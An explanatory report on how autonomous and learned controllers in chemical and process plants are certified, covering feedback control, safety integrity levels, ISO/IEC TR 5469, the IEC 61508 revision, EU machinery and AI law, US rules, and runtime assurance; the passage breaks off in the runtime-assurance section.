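# Certifying autonomous controllers for industry: standards, open stress tests and how to keep them honest

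## What is an autonomous controller, and what keeps a plant safe today?

An autonomous controller is software that chooses and carries out control actions in an industrial plant without a person approving each one. It might open a cooling valve, change the steam supply to a distillation column or start a standby pump. Simple automatic controllers that work like a household thermostat also fit this description, and factories have used them for about a century. Engineers wrote the rules those controllers follow, whereas newer controllers either learn their behaviour from data or simulated experience, or use a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to generate it while the plant runs. Engineers' methods for deciding whether plant software is safe enough to use were developed around the older kind.

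### Loops, models and operators

Nearly all automatic control uses feedback loops. An instrument measures some quantity, and the controller compares it with the value the engineers want (the setpoint) and moves a valve or a motor to shrink the difference. The next measurement shows how well that worked. Suppose a chemical reactor is a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat, with cooling water running through a jacket around it. The setpoint is 350 K, about 77 °C. When the thermometer reads 352 K, the controller opens the cooling-water valve a little further, and at 349 K it closes the valve a little.

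The usual rule for how far to move the valve has three terms. If e is the error, here the measured temperature minus 350, then apart from a constant the valve opening is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time (which removes a lasting offset) and the third to how fast the error is changing. These terms are called proportional, integral and derivative, which gives PID control its name. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes PID as the dominant method at the lowest layer of plant automation, and as difficult to tune when a process is complex or changes over time. Tuning means choosing the three constants. Anyone who knows them can work out what the controller will do for any history of readings.

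A PID loop uses one measurement to adjust one valve. Larger units have many measurements and valves that interact. For example, sending more steam to a distillation column changes its pressure, its liquid level and the purity of the product. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these interactions with an explicit mathematical model of the process. Every minute or so, it predicts how the unit would respond to various moves over, say, the next hour, and picks the sequence that best meets the operating objective while keeping the variables inside their limits. It makes only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. These moves are often new setpoints for the PID loops underneath. Although the computation can be heavy and, as Bloor and colleagues note, uncertainty and strong nonlinearity both cause problems for MPC, an engineer can inspect the model and the limits.

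Operators in a control room supervise all this. They change setpoints, switch loops to manual and respond to alarms, but they respond less well when there are too many. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, recommends at most one alarm per operator every ten minutes during steady operation. Romania's largest refinery had more than 2 million alarms a month before a clean-up brought the number below 50,000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. The figures come from Emerson, which supplied the alarm software. Two million a month is about 46 a minute across the site. Operators can't read alarms at that rate, so an installed alarm may provide very little protection.

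### When the cooling fails

If the reactor's cooling-water pump stops, the reaction keeps releasing heat and speeds up as it warms. Its rate is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the temperature. With a typical textbook value of 8,750 K for E/R, the reaction runs twice as fast at 360 K as at 350 K, and almost four times as fast at 370 K, as long as reactant remains. Even with the pump running, cooling might not keep up, because at a given flow the heat removed by the jacket grows only in proportion to the temperature gap between tank and water. With water at 300 K, the jacket removes 1.2 times as much heat at 360 K as at 350 K, and 1.4 times as much at 370 K. Past some point the reactor goes into thermal runaway, heating itself faster and faster until the reactant runs out or the vessel fails.

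The temperature loop responds first. It opens the valve all the way, but this has no effect because no water is coming. At 360 K an alarm sounds, and an operator may have a few minutes to start the spare pump or shut off the feed.

At 370 K, the trip (an automatic shutdown on crossing a limit) closes the feed valve and opens an emergency cooling line with its own supply. The trip has its own thermometer, logic unit and valves, because a shared thermometer stuck at 350 K would stop both the controller and the trip from detecting overheating. This separate equipment is called a safety instrumented system. If the pressure keeps building, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel without using software. After that, only containment walls and the emergency services remain.

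### Putting a number on the trip

The trip is an example of a safety function, an automatic action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a specific hazard arises. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on such protective systems working when needed. Functional safety work begins with hazard analysis, most commonly a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant drawings section by section and considers what would follow from deviations such as no flow, reverse flow or higher temperature. For each deviation with a serious outcome, engineers then estimate how often it would occur and how often each protective layer would fail to stop it.

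The reactor's cooling might fail once in ten years. The operator might miss or mishandle the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve might fail to protect the vessel one time in a hundred. Without a trip, the vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in ten thousand years. If the company will tolerate no more than one burst in a million years, the trip has to make bursts a hundred times rarer, so it can fail on no more than one demand in a hundred.

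IEC 61508, the general international standard on functional safety, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
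| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

So the reactor's trip needs SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, from thermometer to valve, so a logic unit good enough for SIL 3 can't make up for a valve that sticks. Besides a low enough calculated failure rate, the standard requires a disciplined way of specifying, designing and checking the system, with more rigour at higher levels.

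The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Even a controller with no safety duties can alter the safety case, because its quality affects the demand rate, meaning how often the process reaches a state in which a safety function has to act. If a learned controller replaced the temperature loop and overheated the reactor about once a year after meeting an unforeseen state, dangerous excursions would begin 1.1 times a year instead of 0.1. To stay within the same target, the trip would have to fail less than once in about 1,100 demands, which is SIL 3.

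Engineers both verify and validate a safety function. Verification means checking that the system matches its specification. For example, engineers apply a signal equivalent to 370 K to the trip's input and check that the feed valve closes within the two seconds the specification requires. Validation means checking that the system does what the plant needs, for instance that closing the feed at 370 K, within two seconds, stops the reaction in that particular vessel. A trip that passes verification can still fail validation, because the specified temperature may be too high.

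### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The algorithm tries actions, receives a cost for each result and gradually arrives at a policy, a rule that turns the current state of the plant into an action. In the formulation that Bloor and colleagues use, the task is to find the policy π that minimises the expected total cost of a run,

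E[ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ],

while every action uₜ stays within what the equipment allows and, at each step, P(xₜ ∈ Xₜ) ≥ 1 − δₜ. For the reactor, x would be the temperature and concentration, u the coolant flow, φ a penalty for straying from 350 K or wasting water, and X the set of states below some critical temperature. The condition on X tolerates a breach with probability δ. Many algorithms deliver something weaker still, because they satisfy constraints only on average, and Bloor and colleagues regard that as typically insufficient for engineering systems. Nor do standard formulations guarantee stability, the property that a disturbed plant settles down again instead of swinging ever more widely.

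MPC minimises much the same kind of sum, but it does so afresh at every step, using a model that people can inspect. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance and produces a policy, a fitted function that is often a neural network with thousands of parameters, none of which means much by itself. Engineers specify the objective and the training procedure but not the valve position for each state of the plant, so verification has very little to compare the policy with.

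The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and drift. According to its introduction, a model trained on data that lack important cases will be wrong about them, and further training on common cases can make it worse on uncommon ones. A well-run reactor spends almost no time near 370 K, so its operating records contain the least data about the conditions where a mistake would be most serious. A controller that keeps learning in service also becomes less like the version engineers tested.

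PID loops and neural networks also differ in their sensitivity to small input changes. If a PID loop's proportional constant is 2% of valve travel per kelvin, a sensor error of half a kelvin moves the valve by 1% through that term, whatever the state of the reactor. A neural network may respond just as mildly across nearly all its input range but sharply in a small part of it. Unless someone has built in or proved a limit on the network's sensitivity, testers have to find any inputs that cause a sharp response.

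In a language-model agent, software around the model turns plant readings, alarm messages and written procedures into text, the model generates a continuation, and the software converts parts of it into commands or database queries. The result can depend on the wording of the procedure or the order of the readings, and with the usual random sampling the same input may produce different outputs. The model's knowledge of the physics is also uneven. Li (2026), in *little m*, warns that general-purpose models may introduce invalid constraints when they formulate an industrial process as an optimisation problem. Li's own agent did much better on IPC-Bench, a set of 50 process-control scenarios given as text and diagrams, but the scoring covered the quality of the models it wrote, and nobody ran those models in a closed loop with a plant.

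### Standards, laws, certificates and benchmarks

These terms have different meanings, though people often use them loosely. A standard is an agreed, published set of requirements or methods. IEC 61508 is one, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Neither is binding unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive and the American rule on process safety management legally require companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to identify and control major hazards. Companies often follow a recognised standard to show inspectors that they have done so.

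A certificate is a formal statement that a particular version of a product met named requirements. A testing firm might issue one for the logic unit in the reactor's trip. The certificate would not cover the reactor, or the unit after somebody installs an uncertified version of its software.

A benchmark, such as IPC-Bench, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare controllers on equal terms. The top scorer may still be unfit to run a reactor, because a ranking doesn't establish what score is safe enough. Someone has to propose that threshold and justify it. Even then, a high score doesn't authorize anyone to use the controller in a plant.

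### What is running now

Learned controllers already operate valves in hazardous plants. In October 2025, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant (Yokogawa, 2025). Acid gas removal uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas, then uses steam to drive them out of the solution so the amine can be reused. The process takes a lot of energy, and hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous.

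Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, then trained the agents and evaluated their reliability on it. The companies then introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the plant's CENTUM VP control system so they can use its existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action, including trips) remained "fully intact".

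Yokogawa and Aramco report 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, steadier operation and fewer manual interventions. These are the companies' own initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. Engineer Live and Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeat them without any measurements of their own, and no independent check appears to be public. The savings may well be real, but they are not evidence about safety, and the announcement includes no count of trips, alarms or handovers to operators that would let a reader judge it. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". A safety engineer would most like to know what that extent is at Fadhili.

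The same algorithm has been in use for longer at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, which adopted it for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored, gives the details. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering waste heat. ENEOS and Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Then, in its first closed-loop run in early 2022, the controller adjusted the valves itself for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. ENEOS says the controller has now run for more than four years without causing any problems, and that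 in its first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

ENEOS kept the controller inside rule-based limits, a simple technique related to runtime assurance, and left the alarms and interlocks active. Operators can switch it off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project. This is sensible engineering, but it means the four uneventful years reflect the controller, its limits and its operators working together on one column. They do not show how the controller would behave without the limits, or on a reactor where the reaction can run away. The technology is also moving from special projects into standard products. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its standard control system that supports "AI control", on sale from 19 November 2026.

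So far, language models have mostly advised plant operators rather than controlled the plant themselves. Honeywell, an American supplier of control systems, released its Experion Operations Assistant in April 2026. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to analyse plant data and warn operators of trouble, leaving them to act. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came 5–10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded. Emerson (2026) describes its new agents for power and water plants similarly and says operators always remain in command. A Yokogawa engineer told Control Global that users can add generative AI to produce recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

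That boundary may not last. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes "automated decisions" as well as recommendations, and demonstrated it live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms with Borouge pilot* lists the Operations Assistant as one of the platform's modules. Honeywell says "AI models" and "AI-powered agents" make the decisions, so it is unclear whether a language model ever selects an action.

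The agents' actions, whatever selects them, belong to a different layer from the valve adjustments at Fadhili, because the agents deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. In the reactor calculation, the operator's response to the alarm reduced the risk by a factor of ten. Honeywell (2026) also expects the platform to let less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. If so, the person who has to take over when an agent fails will be less practised than the original hazard analysis assumed, so someone would have to redo the calculation.

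## What do current standards and laws require?

No process-industry standard gives engineers a method for redoing that calculation for a learned controller. The nearest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024 and reissued unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements that a company could comply with or breach. However, IEC has written some of the report's categories into the drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508.

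According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which companies still use, has little on AI beyond a recommendation, in a table of software techniques, against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies an application in two ways. One is the usage level, which depends on how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. The right-hand column applies the levels to the reactor.

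| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks the trip's thermometer for drift |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A program that writes the trip's logic |
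| B2 | Helps during development, with no automatic decision-making by the function | A program that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned temperature controller |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that reads a copy of the plant's data and forecasts product purity |

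The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In class I, they can develop and review it using existing functional-safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that close the gap. In class III, no known set of methods can yet close it.

One component can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, since reviewers can check them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. If researchers find a better way to verify a part, its class can change even though the part hasn't.

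Combining the two gives a simple table.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 to C | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | Existing functional-safety concepts apply |

The entry for class II is the least helpful. TR 5469 directs engineers to build the requirements from existing standards and from its own later chapters on risks, testing, protective architectures and development processes. The wording is the same for a neural network that trips the reactor and for one that only adjusts the cooling. Presumably the second needs less evidence, but the table doesn't show how much less.

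Under a footnote, AI at levels A1 to C may learn only offline, during development, while AI at level D may also keep learning in service. A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen meets the rule for levels A1 to C, but a controller that updated itself every night from the day's readings would break it.

### Classifying the reactor's controller

Suppose a learned policy replaces the reactor's temperature loop and sets the cooling-water valve, while the separate trip stays unchanged. The policy is not part of the trip and was not used to design it, so levels A and B do not apply. But a bad valve position can heat the reactor until the trip has to act, so the policy falls under level C. TR 5469's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

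Even if the policy runs on its own computer and can't alter the trip's software, it can still affect the trip through the reactor. If the policy closes the valve, the liquid around the trip's thermometer gets hotter. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, which are software partitions that stop one program from interfering with another, but they don't remove this physical connection. To reach level D, the supplier would have to show that something else, such as a simple limiter that the policy can't override, always keeps the temperature down. The limiter would then need its own justification and might well count as a safety function.

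At level D, the plant's engineers must prove the segregation and the control of behaviour. The model can then belong to any class and keep learning. At level C, they must freeze the policy after training and decide its class. If it is class II, they must also assemble the extra requirements, and if it is class III, they have no recognised way to proceed. The hazard analysis at level C must also include the demands that the policy will place on the trip, whereas a true level D system places none.

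The policy's class is debatable. Engineers could reasonably claim class II if the policy is a small network that reads only temperature and concentration and moves one valve, because they can divide the range of inputs into small cells and calculate a bound on the output in each. A language-model agent that reads alarm messages and written procedures has no comparable range of inputs to divide, so class III is the safer assumption for now.

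A note in TR 5469 also describes level C as including AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. This description fits the reactor badly. A policy that overheats the reactor once a year is critical, because a SIL 2 trip is then no longer enough to keep the risk acceptable. The scheme sets no demand rate above which a controller becomes too important for level C.

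### What the scheme leaves out

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA, the occupational-safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, criticised the scheme when it was still a draft. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, appeared in the magazine of KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. They object that the usage levels reflect the AI's influence on the safety function, but not the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A learned controller on a tank of warm water and one on a reactor that can run away would both be level C.

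At levels A and B, the safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which reflects how bad an accident would be because engineers derive it from the hazard analysis. An ordinary temperature controller at level C has no SIL, so neither its level nor its class would show that a mistake could burst a vessel.

Steimers and Bömer also find the technology classes close to circular. Engineers assign the class by asking whether functional-safety standards can handle the technology, yet TR 5469 was written because those standards do not address AI. The class does not depend on features of the technology itself, such as whether anyone can follow how it reaches its outputs. Steimers and Bömer would rather start from the chapter of TR 5469 that discusses such features. The published version does describe them as highly relevant to the classification, but it gives no rule for deriving a class from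 them, so two competent assessors could still put the same neural network in different classes.

### IEC 61508, Edition 3

IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 (Edition 2). The final vote closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, IEC still listed Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and Part 3, on software, as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, a certificate for a trip's logic unit will normally refer to Edition 2.

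One entry in IEC's list of changes to Part 1 clarifies the scope regarding "artificial intelligence", which the drafters prefer to call a "software technology class". The same entry covers human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis, plus references to outside guidance. It gives clause numbers for human factors and security but none for AI, so Part 1 probably has no chapter on how to approve a neural network.

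The drafts that IEC circulated for a vote in 2025 are more specific, but they don't agree with each other. Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The sentence that sets this out doesn't mention class III. The draft of Part 3, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, names classes I, II and III together without conditions, although a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440.

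Read literally, the draft of Part 3 would bring class III software within the standard. That seems to contradict the definition of class III as technology that existing standards cannot handle, and the sentence's garbled grammar suggests an editing error. IEC's lists of changes to the final drafts reproduce neither sentence, so they don't resolve the question. A company with a class III system should not assume that Edition 3 covers it until it has read the published clause.

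A note in the draft of Part 1 could also mislead buyers. It allows the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III, to have a safety integrity level (SIL). A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer for a language-model agent, but the rating would cover failures of the computer and provide no evidence about the commands the agent issues.

The wording of the scope matters because software gets a SIL by meeting the standard's requirements, not by running a trip's program through thousands of real emergencies to show that it fails less than once in a hundred. The introduction to the draft of Part 1 acknowledges that engineers cannot in general put a probability on systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design. It lets them claim the target failure rate if they have met all the requirements. They can present this as a safety case,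 a structured argument backed by evidence.

A wrong valve position from a learned policy is a systematic failure, because a fixed policy will normally make the same mistake every time it gets the same readings. If the policy were part of a safety function, its developers would need a complete set of requirements before they could claim a SIL. TS 22440 has to supply the missing requirements for class II, but nothing supplies them for class III, so developers have no basis for claiming a SIL there, however well the policy performs.

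Several changes to Part 3 would affect learned software inside a safety function, though IEC didn't write them with that in mind. IEC lists new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Retraining a network changes its behaviour everywhere at once, so a developer would have to repeat many tests. IEC also lists new requirements for the offline tools that engineers use to produce safety software, and a program that trains a network probably counts as one.

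Part 3 will also have a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". The 2010 edition used this phrase for software that engineers adapt to a site by filling in data, such as a table of alarm limits, so the annex may not be about neural networks.

### TS 22440, the missing requirements

TS 22440 is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report, it can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to the original proposal, which BSI published for comment, the reason for the project is that the general functional-safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology.

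*Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. They apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system (such as an ordinary trip on a reactor with a learned temperature controller), and to AI that helps engineers design or verify safety functions. Companies are meant to use Part 1 with an existing functional-safety standard, so it won't work as a test on its own.

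Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 works through applications. BSI describes the series as covering all types of AI, with particular detail on machine learning and some general discussion of how security threats can affect safety. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. BSI's description is addressed mainly to people who build AI into safety functions, so a company that buys a learned controller for an ordinary control loop may find that most of the advice concerns the safety trip next to it.

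ISO and IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 of TS 22440 as projects in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and IEC's entry showed no further progress by mid-June. At this early stage, experts can still change the substance of the draft. If Edition 3 of IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440 is complete, it will refer developers of class II software to a series they can't yet buy in full.

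### What a process plant may assume about its controller

A chemical company normally works from IEC 61511, the process-industry standard. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the full set sold since February 2026, still contains the 2016 version of Part 1, with its 2017 amendment. That text predates learned controllers in plants and has no special rules for them, but it limits how much trust an analyst may place in any ordinary control system, termed the basic process control system.

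If the control system does not meet IEC 61511, the analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about 0.09 failures a year, or one in eleven years. Process engineers commonly assume one failure in ten years. SIL 1 for functions that work continuously also begins at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a company that wants to claim a lower failure rate is in effect claiming a SIL and has to design the controller as a safety system.

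Suppose the supplier of the reactor's learned policy promises one dangerous failure in fifty years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The analyst can't use that number unless the policy complies with the standard as a safety system. For safety software written in general-purpose programming languages, IEC 61511 refers back to IEC 61508-3, where the question of the policy's class arises. So the plant gets no credit for the promised failure rate, even if it is accurate.

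The limit caps the reliability an analyst can claim for a controller, but it doesn't justify assuming that a new controller is that reliable. For PID loops, the usual figure rests on decades of experience in thousands of plants. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, while the four years of operation at ENEOS come to about 35,000 hours. An analyst who simply enters the usual figure for a learned policy is relying on evidence from a different technology.

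IEC 61511 also sets no maximum failure rate. A policy that overheats the reactor once a year fails at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about eleven times the limit, and the standard allows this as long as the other layers keep the risk within the company's target. For the ordinary loop, the standard calls for an honest estimate of the failure rate but doesn't explain how to obtain one for a learned policy.

A control system may also help to stop an accident, for instance by closing the feed after an alarm. Unless the system meets the requirements for a safety system, the analyst may credit this action with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. The action must also be sufficiently independent of whatever caused the upset. If one agent both runs the temperature loop and responds to the alarm at 360 K, a single misreading of the reactor could make it fail at both, so the analyst should give the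 response no credit for upsets that the agent causes.

### European machinery and AI law

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers machines with powered moving parts, such as presses, conveyors and robots. It also covers safety components sold separately, including software. It is the first EU machinery law with rules written for machine learning.

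Most manufacturers can assess their own machines and declare that they comply. The regulation instead requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that performs a safety function. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system. An example is a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a press when someone reaches into it.

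It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that its developer trained and then froze. Such a network no longer evolves once it is in the machine, so a manufacturer could argue that self-assessment is enough. But hardly any machine builder would ship a safety function that keeps learning, so if the rule excluded frozen networks, it would cover almost nothing. A manufacturer planning a learned safety function would be wise to involve a notified body early.

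Some duties also apply to autonomous machinery in general. The control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the responsible company must keep that data for a year. These requirements make sense for a robot with a marked-out work area. A chemical reactor has no movement space; the equivalent would be a range of temperatures, pressures and compositions, which the regulation does not mention.

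The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, can classify an autonomous controller as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the controller is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second applies when the controller falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

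In 2026 the EU postponed these duties with an amending law, the Omnibus. The duties for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Omnibus also appears to have removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Machine builders should confirm this in the consolidated text, because it determines which law's paperwork they have to prepare. Either way, the Machinery Regulation's rule on notified bodies takes effect well before the AI Act's high-risk duties.

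The reactor shows how uneven the coverage is. If the vessel runs at more than half a bar above atmospheric pressure, it is pressure equipment under Directive 2014/68/EU, one of the product laws the AI Act refers to. A trip that keeps the vessel within its limits would normally count as a safety accessory and need assessment by an outside body. A neural network in the trip would therefore be high-risk AI from August 2028.

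The learned temperature controller is harder to classify. The AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A controller that can overheat a reactor seems to meet the second part of that definition. But its supplier will describe it as a way to save steam, and may sell it to a plant that has owned the reactor for twenty years. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the controller is then a component of a product that product law requires someone to assess.

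For power and water systems, a recital in the Act narrows the category further. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Monitoring water pressure is one of its examples. A learned controller that balances voltage across a power grid is necessary for the grid to work, so on this reading it could be exempt from the high-risk duties. A court might not accept such a strange result, since a recital only guides interpretation.

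The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and allow human oversight. Before sale, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance to suit its purpose. The Act sets no thresholds for industrial controllers, and suppliers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for the infrastructure uses it lists.

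Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was a main reason for the postponement in the Omnibus. Even once finished, the standards are unlikely to specify a failure rate for a reactor, because they are meant to cover every kind of high-risk AI, from recruitment software to water pump controllers.

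The established harmonised standards for machine safety controls, EN ISO 13849-1 and EN IEC 62061, were written for conventional electronics and software. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are not harmonised, although inspectors and courts may treat them as good practice. A manufacturer with a learned safety function will therefore have to persuade its notified body case by case.

### American rules and guidance

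The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The process safety management rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, applies to plants because of the chemicals they hold, whatever kind of controller they use. It requires employers to analyse hazards, have a procedure for managing changes to the technology and equipment of a covered process, and review safety before restarting a process after a significant modification. Replacing a PID loop with a learned policy is a change of technology, so a covered plant must consider its effect on safety before switching the policy on.

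The rule also requires employers to document that their equipment follows recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as such a practice for safety instrumented systems. The standard's limits on what an analyst may assume about a control system therefore apply here too, and it does not address learned control systems. The rule does not cover plants below the threshold quantities, which for most flammable liquids and gases is 10,000 pounds.

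Official guidance on AI in industrial plants has come from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the particular risks of AI, check whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep humans in charge with a safe fallback for when the AI fails.

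The agencies say more bluntly that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such environments. A plant that followed this advice could let an agent summarise the alarms at the reactor but not decide whether to shut off the feed at 360 K. But the guidance is voluntary, and Honeywell's move towards automated decisions in control rooms suggests that suppliers will test the limits of what counts as a safety decision. The agencies also don't specify an error rate at which their advice would change.

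### Controllers that fall through

The clearest gap is controllers that perform no safety function but can cause an accident. The reactor's learned temperature policy needs no SIL. The Machinery Regulation mostly does not apply to it, the AI Act may or may not apply, and TS 22440 will mainly cover the protection around it. A European plant under the Seveso III Directive still has to control its major hazards, and a covered American plant has to manage the change. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to test the policy before it starts controlling the valve.

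Smaller plants have even less guidance. A factory with a few tonnes of solvent may fall below the thresholds of both Seveso III and the American rule. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to assess risks, but it lets them choose the method. If the factory buys a learned controller for a mixing tank, the only detailed checks on the controller may be those required by the sales contract.

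Where rules do apply, the numerical targets and the test methods are in different documents. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 set failure rates that engineers know how to meet with conventional equipment. TR 5469 describes ways to test AI, and the AI Act makes suppliers choose their own thresholds. The American guidance recommends testing but sets no threshold. An engineer approving the reactor's policy can look up that the plant may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. But none of these documents specifies how many simulated pump failures, stuck valves and false readings the policy must survive before even that figure is believable.

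## Can an independent safety layer make an untrusted controller acceptable?

The strongest case against certifying learned controllers is that engineers can certify the equipment around them instead: a reactor monitor, a simpler fallback controller that can take over, and the trip. Perhaps the policy then doesn't have to survive any particular number of simulated failures. Engineers would treat it as untrusted, meaning it might request any valve position at any moment. If the protective equipment safely handles every such request, a bad policy wastes steam and spoils product but doesn't burst the vessel.

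Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the proof of safety covers only the protective part, so replacing a simple formula with a neural network doesn't make the proof harder. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof every time they retrain the network, which would save a lot of work.

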